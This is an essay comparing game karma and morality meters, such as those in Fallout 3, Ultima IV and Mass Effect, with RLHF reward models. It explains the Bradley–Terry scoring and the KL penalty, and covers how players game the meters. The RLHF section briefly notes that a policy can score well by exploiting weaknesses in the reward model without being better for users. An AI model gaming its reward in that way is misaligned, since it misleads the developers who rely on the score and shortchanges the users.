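# What scalar moral scoring gets wrong, from game karma systems to reward models

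## How a moral score works in a game and in AI training

Many video games have what players call a morality meter or karma system, which tracks how good or evil the player's character has been. Designers assign points to acts they regard as good or evil, and the game keeps a running total. Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, also put a number on goodness. They train one model, the reward model, to rate responses, then use its ratings to train another model. Both scores are scalar, meaning each is a single number, so any two characters, or any two responses, can be ranked as higher, lower or equal.

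Game scholars and critics have objected to morality meters for years, often because the meters reduce conduct to a number. Reward models do this too. Whether the same objections apply to them depends on how each score is produced and used.

### Points, totals and thresholds

Before a game ships, its designers decide which acts count and how many points each is worth. Suppose returning a lost purse earns 10 points, a theft loses 5 and a murder loses 100. A character who has returned twelve purses and murdered one shopkeeper has a score of +20, which counts as good. This scoring is compensatory, meaning that enough points gained from one kind of act make up for any loss from another. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno, in *Categorizing Morality Systems Through the Lens of Fallout*, describe the same arithmetic in the Fallout role-playing games, where enough good deeds override an evil reputation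 however bad the earlier acts were. They also note that the score changes as soon as the player acts, even if no other character sees it.

Acts that the designers left off the list don't change the score. For listed acts, the program can record what the player did and what happened as a result, but not why the player did it. Heron and Belford (2014), in *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?*, argue that this pushes designers towards scoring outcomes and makes the designer the final moral authority in the game's world. An act counts as good in that world if the designers decided that it should raise the score.

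Games differ in how much of their moral scoring they show. Many put a meter on the character sheet, the screen that lists attributes such as strength, and label its ends "light side" and "dark side" or "paragon" and "renegade". Others hide part of the scoring. According to PC Gamer's *Why math is strangling videogame morality*, *Quest for Glory II* hid one moral score but displayed another, called Honor.

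The total matters mostly when it crosses a threshold. In the invented game, a healing power might unlock at +250, and a gang of thieves might offer membership at −250. Heron and Belford note that games regularly tie late powers, equipment and dialogue to a certain value at the good or evil end, and that the player's moral choices may also determine the ending. A character who stays near the middle can miss both sets of rewards.

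Some systems keep more than one total. Heron and Belford classify systems by how many moral axes they have and by whether the two ends of an axis share a value. On an exclusive axis, a step towards good is also a step away from evil, while on a complementary axis the game counts each end separately, so a character can be high on both.

| Type of system | What the game stores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
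| One axis, exclusive | One value, marking a place between two extremes | *Fallout 3*, *Knights of the Old Republic* |
| One axis, complementary | A separate value for each extreme | *Mass Effect 3*, *Star Wars: The Old Republic* |
| Several axes, exclusive | One value per axis, which together fix the character's "alignment" | *Planescape: Torment*, *The Walking Dead* |
| Several axes, complementary | A value for how strongly each quality is present | *Ultima IV*, *Alter Ego* |
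| Reflective | No moral value at all; any judgement is up to the player | *The Sims*, *Heavy Rain* |

A moral score is strictly scalar only if good and evil share a single axis, so that moving toward one means moving away from the other. Separate counts of good and evil can't rank characters until someone picks a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking. Suppose one character has 80 good points and 60 evil points, and another has 40 good and 10 evil. Subtracting evil from good puts the second character ahead, 30 to 20, but counting only good points puts the first ahead.

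### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody could list all the acts open to a chatbot, because users may ask it anything and each question has countless possible answers. Developers instead collect judgements about particular answers and fit a score to those judgements. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages. A language model that has already learned to predict text first imitates good answers written by people. Next, people compare answers, and developers train the reward model on those comparisons. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The model being adjusted is called the policy, the field's word for an agent seen as a rule for choosing what to do or say.

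*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes the classic version. Its researchers hired about 40 contractors, gave them between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the responses rather than mark each one out of ten. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so raters produce a lot of data from reading each set once. People often find comparing responses easier than giving each a number, and do it more reliably, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes a shift from human raters towards other language models, which cuts costs but introduces problems such as a bias towards longer answers.

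To turn comparisons into a number, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 1 and never quite gets there.

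The formula can also be used to calculate the gap in score between two responses from how often raters choose one over the other. Suppose raters choose A over B 75% of the time. The odds are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so rA − rB = ln 3, or about 1.1. Now suppose they also choose B over a third response, C, 75% of the time. Then B scores 1.1 above C and A scores 2.2 above C, so the formula gives a 90% chance that a rater will choose A over C, even if no one has compared the two. If raters actually choose C over A more often than not, no set of scores can fit all three results, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

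*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference, so scores of 1.1 and 0 give the same 75% chance that a rater prefers the first response as scores of 101.1 and 100. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier use of the method, rescaled its scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a karma total, by contrast, zero usually stands for neutral conduct and a negative score for bad conduct. The difference between two reward scores also doesn't measure how much better one response is. If A is only slightly better than B but every rater notices,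 A will win nearly every comparison and score much higher.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in one common model, LLaMA 7B). In the simple form that Liu and colleagues set out, the new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a single score. During training, the loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If its scores favoured the chosen response by 1.1, the loss is 0.29. If they favoured the rejected response by 1.1, the loss is 1.39. Repeated small adjustments to the weights reduce the average loss, and the finished model can score responses that no rater has read.

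The last stage puts this score to use. In the InstructGPT procedure, the training program draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm alters the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm does not maximise the bare score, though. It maximises

score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

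averaged over many prompts and responses. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and developers set its strength with β. If training has made some response ten times as likely as it was at the start, that response carries a penalty of about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the literature calls the whole term a KL penalty.

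Developers need the penalty because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons. A policy that drifts far enough may produce responses that score well because of a weakness in the reward model but are no better for the user. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. AI researchers use the term overoptimisation for cases where optimising a proxy too far worsens the outcome it is meant to measure.

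Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation. But a preference score is still implicit in the probabilities the policy assigns to each response.

### What the score is for

Karma meters in games and reward models in AI training produce similar-looking numbers that are used differently. A score can serve four purposes, and most systems combine some of them.

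A moral score can record conduct, as the running total on a character sheet does. A reward model can do something similar when developers use it to compare models. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, chose among versions of their imitation-trained model using reward scores.

A player who is unsure which of two options the game counts as decent can use the meter as a guide by checking which way each option would move it. *Morality meters and their impacts on moral choices in videogames* (Formosa, 2022) distinguishes players' use of a meter as a moral guide from their use of it as a score, and a single player may switch between the two.

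It can pay out rewards, as when a threshold opens a new power. The player wants the power, and the score is the price.

A score can also shape the agent through training, as it does in RLHF. When a response scores 2, the training algorithm uses that number to calculate a change to the policy. The word "reward" is a little misleading here, because the policy doesn't receive anything it could spend or enjoy.

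A player can ignore a morality meter. Thwaites (2023), in *Good vs evil*, reports that most players in one set of experiments ignored the meter when the right choice was clear and turned to it when the choice was ambiguous. A meter may change how somebody plays, but only through what that person notices, wants and decides. In RLHF, by contrast, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The score can therefore change the policy even if the policy has no representation of the score, and the policy cannot ignore it.

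Karma accumulates over a character's whole life, so returning enough lost purses can offset an old murder. A reward model usually scores one response to one prompt, so a kind answer yesterday doesn't raise the score of a harmful one today. Good can still offset bad within a response, because a single overall score has to cover everything in it. Song describes newer methods that address this by scoring the steps of a long answer separately. Good can also offset bad across prompts during training. The algorithm that trains the policy maximises an average over prompts, so it can favour a change that gains a little on a great many prompts and loses badly on a few.

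### Three complaints about morality meters

*Arguing for False Moral Dilemmas in Games* (Deslongchamps-Gagnon, 2024) notes that critics who study games and ethics have singled out role-playing games with moral systems for neutralising moral engagement, while praising games without a moral meter, such as *Papers, Please*.

One complaint is that players pick whichever answers earn the most points for their chosen path, whether or not they agree with them. Another is that the meter oversimplifies dilemmas, because it reduces a choice with several considerations on each side to a number of points of good or evil. PC Gamer blames the equation itself for the loss of nuance. The third is that the meter ignores context. In an example from Heron and Belford, a player who kills raiders for pleasure moves towards "good" just as one who kills them to protect a town does.

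## Ultima IV and Fallout 3: eight virtue counters and one karma total

*Ultima IV: Quest of the Avatar*, a 1985 role-playing game, was one of the earliest games to score its players' morals. Parents had objected to the amount of fighting in the earlier *Ultima* games, and the designer, Richard Garriott, set out to make one in which players would have to behave more morally. The player's character travels from Earth to the land of Britannia to become the Avatar, the embodiment of eight virtues: honesty, compassion, valour, justice, sacrifice, honour, spirituality and humility.

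The program keeps a hidden counter for each virtue, and Heron and Belford list some of the acts that change the counters. Players build honesty by answering questions truthfully and never stealing from shops, and humility by passing up a chance to boast. They build valour by never retreating from a fight, and compassion by letting creatures that aren't evil retreat. Once a counter is high enough, the player must find a rune, usually hidden in a town, that gives access to the virtue's shrine, and then meditate there.

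Players could check their progress only by travelling back to the castle and asking a character called Hawkwind the Seer. The PC Gamer writer played the game with friends when they were 12, and they argued over which actions counted as virtuous. Snakes didn't seem evil, so killing one might be cruel, but running away might be cowardly. If somebody asked whether they were brave, they didn't know whether to say yes and be honest or say no and be humble. When he replayed the game as an adult, he was disappointed to learn that it handled these questions by raising and lowering eight numbers.

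Those eight numbers have one advantage over a single total. The player needs a high enough score in every virtue, so extra compassion can't make up for dishonesty. Suppose the pass mark were 80 in each virtue. A player with 90 in seven virtues and 10 in honesty would fail, even though the scores add up to 640, the same total as eight scores of 80. Within a single virtue, though, good acts can still cancel bad ones. PC Gamer reports that players have calculated how to rob the king, Lord British, of all his money and then cancel the penalty by paying a blind shopkeeper the right price.

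### Forty bottles of water

*Fallout 3* (2008) puts every scored act on one scale. The player's character starts with 0 karma points, and the total can range from −1,000 to +1,000. According to a fan-written guide on Fandom, a character is "good" from +250 and "very good" from +750, "evil" from −250 and "very evil" from −750, and neutral between −250 and +250. Players see the band and a title but never the number (*Karma*, on The Vault, another fan-written guide). They can tell which way the total is moving because a message appears in the corner of the screen whenever the game adds or subtracts karma (*RewardKarma*, on GECK Wiki, a reference for the game's editing software).

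*There Is No Solution!* (Bosman, 2019) lists many of the acts that change a player's karma. Players gain karma by freeing slaves or giving money to a church, and lose it by stealing or breaking into someone's computer. They also gain karma by selling fingers cut from the corpses of evil characters, and lose it by selling the ears of good characters.

The largest penalty in these guides is for destroying Megaton, a town built around an unexploded nuclear bomb. The player can disarm the bomb for the sheriff or, for a fee, set it off and kill almost everyone there. The Vault's *The Power of the Atom* lists −1,000 for setting it off and +200 for disarming it without asking for money. Giving a thirsty beggar a bottle of purified water earns +50, according to CivisRomanus, a player who published a modification to the game.

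Formosa, Ryan and Staines (2016), in *Papers, Please and the Systemic Approach to Engaging Ethical Expertise in Videogames*, point out that a player can therefore make up for mass murder by piling water bottles on beggars. The sum for a character who starts at 0 and destroys Megaton looks like this:

| Bottles given afterwards | Karma | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | Very evil |
| 6 | −700 | Evil |
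| 16 | −200 | Neutral |
| 25 | +250 | Good |
| 35 | +750 | Very good |
| 40 | +1,000 | Very good (the maximum) |

The man who wants Megaton destroyed normally pays 500 caps, the game's currency. The Vault's *Purified water* lists a bottle's value as 20 caps, so, ignoring any shopkeeper's mark-up, the fee for destroying the town buys the 25 bottles that make the killer "good". Players do use karma this way. UHS's *Fallout 3 Hints* suggests stealing a lot and then giving a beggar some water to make up for it. CivisRomanus wrote the modification, which lets players hand over all the bottles at once, because going from very evil to very good meant offering water 40 times, one bottle at a time, which was annoying.

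The scale's limits distort the total further. A character at +1,000 who destroys Megaton drops to 0, which is neutral, and needs to give away only five bottles of water to count as good again. A character at −1,000 who destroys it loses nothing, because the total can't go lower.

Fallout 3's karma total has two separate faults. The first is its exchange rate, which makes 20 bottles of water equal to a town. Designers could change the rate so that each bottle earned a single point, and the killer would then need 1,250 bottles to become good. The second fault is that there is an exchange rate at all. Requiring more bottles won't satisfy someone who thinks that no amount of charity cancels a murder, and a running total can't represent that view without a special rule.

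*Fallout 3* has some special rules of this kind, which use history that the program stores but the karma rating leaves out. Once a character's karma has been evil, bounty hunters called Regulators pursue that character even if the karma later recovers, and mercenaries do the same to anyone who has ever been good. The closing film also shows the destruction of Megaton if the player caused it.

Formosa, Ryan and Staines trace the problem to a double translation. The program first turns an event in the story, such as blowing up a city, into points. It then turns the total back into a story category, such as good or evil, that other characters react to. The first step loses what made the event important in the story, and the second can't restore it. They call the result ludonarrative dissonance, a critics' term for a clash between what a game's rules imply and what its story does.

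### Acts without motives

In *Fallout 3*, giving away a bottle of water earns 50 points whatever the player's reason. Heron and Belford raise the same problem about *Ultima IV*. A player may leave the shops alone only because stealing would spoil the score, let a creature escape for fear of losing to it, or kill an evil one for the experience points, which make a character stronger. The counters change as they would if the player had acted from honesty, compassion or courage. Heron and Belford don't think this invalidates Garriott's experiment, but they think it makes the idea hard to engage with for players who haven't already accepted the premise.

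The example of the player who hunts raiders for pleasure comes from *Fallout: New Vegas* (2010), which uses the same karma scale as *Fallout 3* and has a gang of raiders called the Fiends. Fandom reports that killing some Fiends earns 100 points each, twice as many as a bottle of water earns in *Fallout 3*. It advises players who want to stay neutral to kill Fiends when their karma is too low and steal when it is too high. PC Gamer describes a player who is trying to be a villain but gains karma by fighting back when raiders attack.

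These two cases need different remedies. The program records who fired first, so designers could add a rule that withholds karma for killing in self-defence, though they would need a further rule for the next case they had overlooked. Nothing records whether the player enjoyed the killing, so no rule based on the recorded facts can take it into account.

Designers can try to infer a motive from what the player gives up. In the Megaton quest, players get the 200 points for disarming the bomb only if they don't ask for the cash reward, presumably because turning down money suggests a wish to help. This works only until players learn the rule, because someone who needs karma more than caps will then turn down the money for selfish reasons.

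Designers can also ask players about their motives. *Alter Ego*, a text game from the 1980s that simulates a whole life, had players choose a mood along with each action, so that doing something mischievously could turn out differently from doing it maliciously. Heron and Belford know of no later game that has attempted this on the same scale, and they think a list of motives to tick would be jarring or tedious in most games. Players could also pick whichever motive scored best.

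It can be hard even to tell whether a choice was deliberate. In *The Walking Dead* (2012), a story game about surviving among zombies, Heron had a few seconds to save one of two people and saved the wrong one because he misread the controls. He had no way to explain in the game that he had panicked.

Karma in Fallout 3 changes even when nobody sees the act, so it can't just measure what other people think of the character. If it did, leaving out motives would be a smaller fault, since other people can't see motives either.

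*New Vegas* deals with that partly by scoring reputation separately, tracking the player's fame and infamy with each of several factions, including an expanding republic and an army of slavers. GECK Wiki describes a function that adds to either score in one of five amounts, depending on the size of the deed. According to Fandom, neither fame nor infamy can be lost, with one scripted exception. A player who helps a faction and then betrays it has both fame and infamy with that faction.

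This stops good deeds from erasing bad ones, at least in the stored record. It also replaces the single judge with several, so an act that pleases the slavers may appal the republic. Formosa, Ryan and Staines think such meters encourage players to consider how others see their moral identity. They add that it is difficult to make players care what a faction thinks when its characters are thinly written.

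Separate faction reputations still don't account for motive. A player who helps a faction out of loyalty gains as much esteem as one who wants its favours. Reputation also doesn't measure goodness, since a character can be popular with slavers. The game still keeps a karma total for that purpose, which matters less than in *Fallout 3* and still rises for the Fiend hunter.

### Tenpenny Tower

The complaint that scoring oversimplifies dilemmas is easiest to examine in a *Fallout 3* quest called "Tenpenny Tower". Rich people live in the tower, a fortified luxury hotel in the wasteland. A group of ghouls, humans disfigured by radiation but with ordinary minds, wants to move in. The residents despise ghouls and refuse to admit them. The ghouls' leader, Roy Phillips, threatens to get in anyway.

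Bosman sets out four options:

- Kill Phillips and his companions for the tower's head of security, who pays well. Bosman gives the result as good karma.
- Open a way in through the basement, so that Phillips can send in feral ghouls, which have lost their minds, to kill the residents. This earns bad karma.
- Kill the residents in person, which also earns bad karma.
- Persuade the owner and five of the most bigoted residents to let the ghouls in. This is the hardest option, and it earns good karma.

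The sources disagree about how killing Phillips affects karma. In *Tenpenny Tower*, the notes to a player-made modification of the quest, FMod says that one change removes a significant karma penalty for killing him, which implies that the original game imposes one. Killing him may therefore lower karma even if completing the quest raises it.

Bosman took the peaceful route when he played, and felt clever for having found it. Humans and ghouls seemed to be living together happily. When he returned two in-game days later, the ghouls had murdered all the original residents. The game had awarded him good karma for the peaceful settlement, and the massacre did not change his karma.

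The karma score leaves out much of what the player has to judge. The residents are bigots, but they are right to think Phillips, the ghouls' violent leader, is dangerous, and the ghouls have a just complaint. A player has to weigh both groups' claims, guess whether a promise will be kept and decide how much risk to impose on other people. According to Bosman, killing the ghouls and making peace with them both earn good karma, so two players who disagreed about everything that mattered in the quest could finish it with the same rating.

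Heron and Belford describe games as judging acts by their outcomes, but here the program scores the agreement and not the massacre that follows. An outcome affects the score only if a designer has tied it to points. Bosman considers the missing penalty a strength because it adds to the player's sense of moral ambiguity, but it may equally be that nobody wrote a rule for the massacre.

The karma total simplifies the record of the choice, but the situation itself remains complicated. Bosman was shocked by what he found despite the karma award. FMod disliked the lack of a better ending enough to write one, in which the player lets the ghouls move in and then prevents the massacre by dealing with Phillips. The simplified record can still affect how players think about their next choice if they have learned to look at the number.

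In another *Fallout 3* quest, "Oasis", a man named Harold has slowly turned into a tree and begs the player to end his life, but a community depends on him because he makes the land around him fertile. Deslongchamps-Gagnon observes that scholars have praised this quest partly because the game awards no karma for the decision.

### Reactive and reflective players

In his theory of why the number matters, Miguel Sicart, a game scholar at the IT University of Copenhagen, distinguishes reactive from reflective players. A reactive player treats the game as a system and looks for the strategy that works best. A reflective player also needs a strategy, but asks what following it means, personally and culturally. To a reactive player, Tenpenny Tower is a choice between payments, and according to UHS, letting the feral ghouls in is by far the most lucrative option.

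Sicart objects that moral scoring invites reactive play just when a game seems to call for reflection. Once the program labels the good option, players who want to be good need to know only the scoring rules and have less reason to work out what is good themselves. In a passage that Deslongchamps-Gagnon quotes, Sicart writes that "it is the game that tells them what is good and what is bad".

In *What does it mean for a video game to be moral?*, Moniz summarises his argument that, besides using moral scores, games weaken dilemmas by being solvable and reloadable. Players expect any problem a designer sets to have a solution, and if they dislike the result they can load an earlier save and choose again.

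Sicart compares good moral dilemmas to wicked problems, a term the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used in 1973. Wicked problems, such as where to route a motorway through a city, lack the clear goal and test for success of a tame problem such as a chess puzzle. People disagree about what the problem is, no solution is simply right, and nobody can try out a solution and then undo it. Sicart turned this into ten requirements for moral dilemmas in games, including that the game should not report its evaluation of the outcome as a quantity.

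Bosman thinks that few games meet this standard, and uses it to classify the dilemmas that games contain. He asks whether a problem prompts moral thinking, whether the player can get around it by reloading, how long its consequences last, whether it has an ideal solution, and what feedback the player gets.

| Type of problem | What the player can do about it | Bosman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tame | Pick the option that suits a chosen path, good or evil | Everyday karma choices in *Fallout 3*, such as theft or giving water |
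| Semi-wicked | Think about it morally, or reload until the best result turns up | Calming an angry teammate, Wrex, in *Mass Effect* |
| Real wicked | Judge without knowing that the game is scoring the choice; any ideal answer is clear only afterwards | Sparing enemies who surrender in *Metro: Last Light* |
| Super wicked | Choose, knowing or later discovering that no option is right | Tenpenny Tower; saving one of two teammates in *Mass Effect* |

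*Fallout 3* is at both ends of this table with the same karma scale, so a single total evidently doesn't make every choice shallow. It does the most damage when the choice contains little else, as with the beggar and the water. *Metro: Last Light* also scores moral choices and uses the result to select an ending. First-time players don't know this, so they can't play for points, although the program still reduces their conduct to a tally.

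One objection to Bosman's top category is that players can reload after the massacre at Tenpenny Tower. He answers that few would, because most keep only their latest save and would have to repeat hours of play. The quest's wickedness therefore depends partly on how players save their games.

### What is left over after the best choice

Some regret still seems fitting when a player thinks hard about Tenpenny Tower and picks the least bad option. In the 1960s the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that when two obligations conflict, acting on one doesn't cancel the other. A person who must break a promise to save a life should save the life, but still owes something to the person who relied on the promise. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder.

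A net score hides the harm done by an option that comes out ahead. Suppose a designer scores one option as +100 for the people it saves and −60 for the people it betrays, and a second, harmless option as +30. The first option wins, 40 to 30. The player's total then rises by 40, just as it would for a favour that hurt nobody, and the 60 isn't recorded. Separate counters for good and bad conduct would preserve the 60, but they still wouldn't show whom the player had wronged or what might be done about it.

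According to Deslongchamps-Gagnon, the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse holds that a good person in such a case hesitates, looks for other options, chooses with regret and commits to putting right the harm done. Games can use their characters to allow for this response. In *The Walking Dead*, the player looks after a young girl named Clementine, who sees what the player does and worries aloud or cries, even over harm that the player could hardly have avoided. In *The Witcher 3* (2015), the player can give a dying woman a potion that may save her or kill her. A PC Gamer writer gave it to her and she lived. Some 50 hours of play later, he met her boyfriend, who told him that she had never spoken again. The boyfriend didn't know whether to thank him or curse him.

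### Hard choices without a meter

In Lucas Pope's *Papers, Please* (2013), the player is a border inspector in Arstotzka, a fictional authoritarian state in the 1980s. The inspector checks travellers' documents against a growing list of rules and decides whether to admit each traveller. Formosa, Ryan and Staines describe the financial pressure on the inspector, who earns $5 for each traveller processed correctly. Rent and food start at $20 a night each and heating at $10, so paying for all three initially takes ten correct decisions a day. The first two mistakes cost only the lost earnings, but further mistakes bring increasing fines. If the inspector's family goes without food or heat for too long, its members fall ill and may die.

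One traveller has valid papers but his wife does not, and he asks the inspector to let her through. Another will die without an operation that he can't get at home. Admitting the wife or the sick man is an error under the rules, and the inspector loses money for it. The game never labels these as moral choices and never rates the player as good or evil. Players in a hurry may not notice that they had a choice.

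Over a full game, the inspector deals with three or four hundred travellers, which raises a problem of fairness that no single scripted choice could show. A player may decide to admit people who are joining a husband or wife, then find there are too many to let in and still pay the rent. The player also can't check stories or question people further, so they tend to show mercy to whoever tells the most moving story.

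*Papers, Please* does have a scalar score, which is money. The player is under constant pressure to earn it and can try to maximise it. Formosa, Ryan and Staines quote a record-holding speedrunner (someone who tries to finish a game as fast as possible), who explained that if he seemed heartless towards some travellers, it was only because they talked too much. But nobody would mistake the inspector's savings for a measure of goodness. A player who turns away the sick man and collects $5 can see that the choice that pays is not the right one. In *Fallout 3* the score is labelled "good", so a player has to reject the game's own verdict to notice when the score and the right choice differ.

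Leaving out a meter also has drawbacks. Because characters in *Papers, Please* have only a few lines each and the rules reward speed, players can start to care only about efficiency, which Formosa, Ryan and Staines call ethical fading. The effect suits this game because Pope wanted players to feel how a decent person becomes an uncaring cog, but Formosa, Ryan and Staines warn that it could be a serious obstacle in other games.

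### In defence of biased dilemmas

Much of this criticism assumes that a good moral choice in a game should be a true dilemma, with serious moral reasons on each side and no rewards to sway the player. Deslongchamps-Gagnon argues that this standard is mistaken and that critics apply it inconsistently. In the shooter *BioShock* (2007), the player can rescue mutated children or kill them to gain power. Critics dismiss this choice because the right answer is obvious and only selfishness makes it difficult. Yet the same critics admire *Papers, Please*, where the right answer is just as obvious when a traveller named Katya arrives without documents and says that her life is in danger.

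On this view, Katya's case engages players because it is biased. Letting her in may cost money that a sick relative needs, and too many penalties can end the game. Giving a present in *Animal Crossing*, a gentle village game, hardly tests anyone, because generosity means little when the giver sacrifices nothing. Following Hursthouse, Deslongchamps-Gagnon holds that difficult circumstances exercise a person's character, and that hesitating over Katya and regretting a refusal show moral engagement, whichever choice the player makes. By the same reasoning, "Oasis" is weaker than its admirers think, because the player has nothing to lose.

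Schulzke (2009), in *Moral Decision Making in Fallout*, defends the Fallout games on related grounds. He calls them a training ground for what Aristotle called phronesis, the practical wisdom to know how to act in a particular situation. He considers the games' sanctions part of the training, because the games force players to test their values and then respond to what players choose.

The reply works better for *Papers, Please* than for karma, because it shows that incentives can leave a moral choice intact, and even strengthen it, when they discourage doing right. Karma, though, usually rewards the player for doing right. A thirsty character who gives away the last bottle of water might be showing real generosity, but the 50 points make it harder for anyone to tell, perhaps including the player. Deslongchamps-Gagnon doesn't defend such rewards, and criticises the role-playing game *Fable*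 for encouraging players to choose by the rewards at either end of its moral scale.

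## Mass Effect: a moral score that unlocks rewards

*Mass Effect* (2007–2012), a trilogy of science-fiction role-playing games by the studio BioWare, rewards players for a high moral score with more dialogue options. The player's character, Commander Shepard, earns Paragon points for compassionate or heroic acts and Renegade points for ruthless or callous ones. High scores let Shepard charm or threaten people into backing down, which can prevent a fight or keep a friend alive.

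PC Gamer describes Shepard as always on the side of good, following the rules as a Paragon and ignoring them as a Renegade, so the two scores don't quite mean good and evil. The scores are separate, and neither can fall. The philosopher Erica Neely, in *The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games* (2019), prefers this to a single total because good acts can't erase bad ones, as they can in *Fallout 3*. People still played for points, though, because BioWare used the scores to unlock dialogue.

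### How each game unlocked dialogue

In the first game, persuasion depended on two skills, Charm and Intimidate. A higher Paragon score unlocked more ranks of Charm, which the player then had to buy with skill points, as Gameplay Tips' *Mass Effect Legendary Edition* explains. Renegade points did the same for Intimidate. UHS notes that this was circular, since players could earn some Paragon points only by using Charm. Moral points also brought bonuses unrelated to persuasion, such as 10% more health.

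*Mass Effect 2* (2010) dropped the skills and checked the scores directly, but it no longer asked for a fixed number of points. The clearest account of the rule comes from a player called Ieldra. Ieldra (2016), in *Mass Effect 2: Persuasion Guide*, paraphrases a post by Dusty Everman of BioWare. When Shepard first enters an area, the program adds up all the Paragon points on offer there and adds them to a running total of what the player could have earned so far. It does the same for Renegade points. When a conversation includes a Charm option, the program calculates

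Paragon ratio = Paragon score / Paragon points available in all areas visited so far

and compares the result with a minimum that the designers set for that conversation. If the ratio is too low, the option appears in grey and the player can't select it. Ieldra warns that some details may be wrong, but GameSpot's *Mass Effect Dev Reveals Most Players Refused To Be The Bad Guy* also describes the second game's system as based on percentages.

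This rule works against a player who judges each case on its merits. Such a player might be gentle with a frightened witness but harsh with the krogan, an alien people who may take mercy for weakness, as PopMatters' *Bioware Finally Gets the Morality Meter Right in 'Mass Effect 3'* (2012) points out. Suppose this player earns 40% of the Paragon points and 40% of the Renegade points, giving neutral replies the rest of the time, and that a hard conversation needs a ratio of 0.75. The player has imported a character from the first game with the largest possible starting bonus, which Ieldra gives as 190 points on each score. A second player starts with the same bonus and earns 90% of the Paragon points.

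| Paragon points available so far | Case-by-case player's score | Ratio | Committed Paragon's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 270 | 1.35 | 370 | 1.85 |
| 400 | 350 | 0.88 | 550 | 1.38 |
| 800 | 510 | 0.64 | 910 | 1.14 |
| 1,200 | 670 | 0.56 | 1,270 | 1.06 |

The case-by-case player's score more than doubles over the game, but the option still disappears because the starting bonus counts for less as more points become available. If Renegade points are equally plentiful, the Renegade ratio falls in the same way, so late in the game this Shepard can neither charm nor threaten. Entering a new area also lowers the ratio, even before Shepard speaks to anyone there. If the player with 510 points enters an area that offers 100 more, the ratio drops from 0.64 to 0.57.

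Some of the highest-stakes checks come late. When crew members Jack and Miranda fight, Shepard needs a high enough ratio to keep both of them loyal. A disloyal crew member is more likely to die in the final mission. In *Can't Get Jack/Miranda Loyal?*, a thread on the Giant Bomb forum, a player with an almost full Paragon bar can't work out why the option to keep both loyal is unavailable. Another player suggests reassigning Shepard's skill points at the ship's upgrade terminal, because one skill multiplies the moral scores. According to Ieldra, the best version of that skill doubles them, which would lift the case-by-case player from 0.56 to 1.12 and make Shepard persuasive again without having done anything kind.

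Even doubling the scores doesn't unlock every option. Ieldra found that players had to edit their saved game to settle a quarrel between two other crew members, Tali and Legion, using the approach they had used less. BioWare improved the system for a 2021 remaster so that players could reach such moments more reliably, according to PC Gamer's *BioWare is making some major changes to Mass Effect for the remaster*.

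BioWare had already changed the rule in *Mass Effect 3* (2012). In *Mass Effect 3's reputation system explained*, Senior quotes BioWare's Patrick Weekes, who explains that the studio had intended many of the hardest Charm options in the second game as fun extras, but players felt they had to play pure Paragon or lose them. The third game adds the Paragon and Renegade scores into a total called Reputation, which unlocks both Charm and Intimidate. A Shepard with 500 Paragon points and 100 Renegade points has the same options as one with 300 of each.

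This removed the penalty for mixing the two approaches, but it also removed most of the moral content from the score that unlocks rewards. Reputation rises with kindness, with ruthlessness, and with many important acts that count as neither, so it mainly measures how much Shepard has done. Weekes advised players who were just short of the next threshold to do a couple of side quests.

*Mass Effect 2* kept two scores, but players still felt they had to pick a side and play towards one extreme. The single total in *Mass Effect 3* relieved that pressure. What each score unlocked therefore explains the pressure better than the number of scores does.

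### Three ways to game a meter

People who complain that players "game the meter" may mean any of three behaviours, and a designer would need a different remedy for each.

Players can choose an action by its moral label without wanting any reward. The PopMatters critic admits that in the first game he chose Paragon actions because he wanted to be the good guy, without considering the situation. *Mass Effect 2* made choosing by label easier by printing Charm options in blue and Intimidate options in red. Hiding the colours and names would prevent this, even if the points stayed.

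Some players commit to one extreme for its payoff. UHS's *Mass Effect 2 Hints* advises players to pick a side before starting a new game and to take that side's option whenever they have to choose. These players use the label only to find out which score will go up. *Mass Effect 3* kept the labels but pooled the scores, which removed the reason to commit.

Consistent choices don't prove this motive. Sicart complains about players who reload when they dislike a result. Neely replies that they may be developing a particular kind of character and thinking about that character's whole story instead of a single act.

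Players who avoid the extremes still have to calculate. In a guide for people who want both kinds of persuasion available throughout *Mass Effect 2*, Ieldra advises them to go against their usual approach in conversations that matter little, and to stay away from whole planets until the hard conversations are over. Ieldra concedes that this compromises role-playing but sees no way around it.

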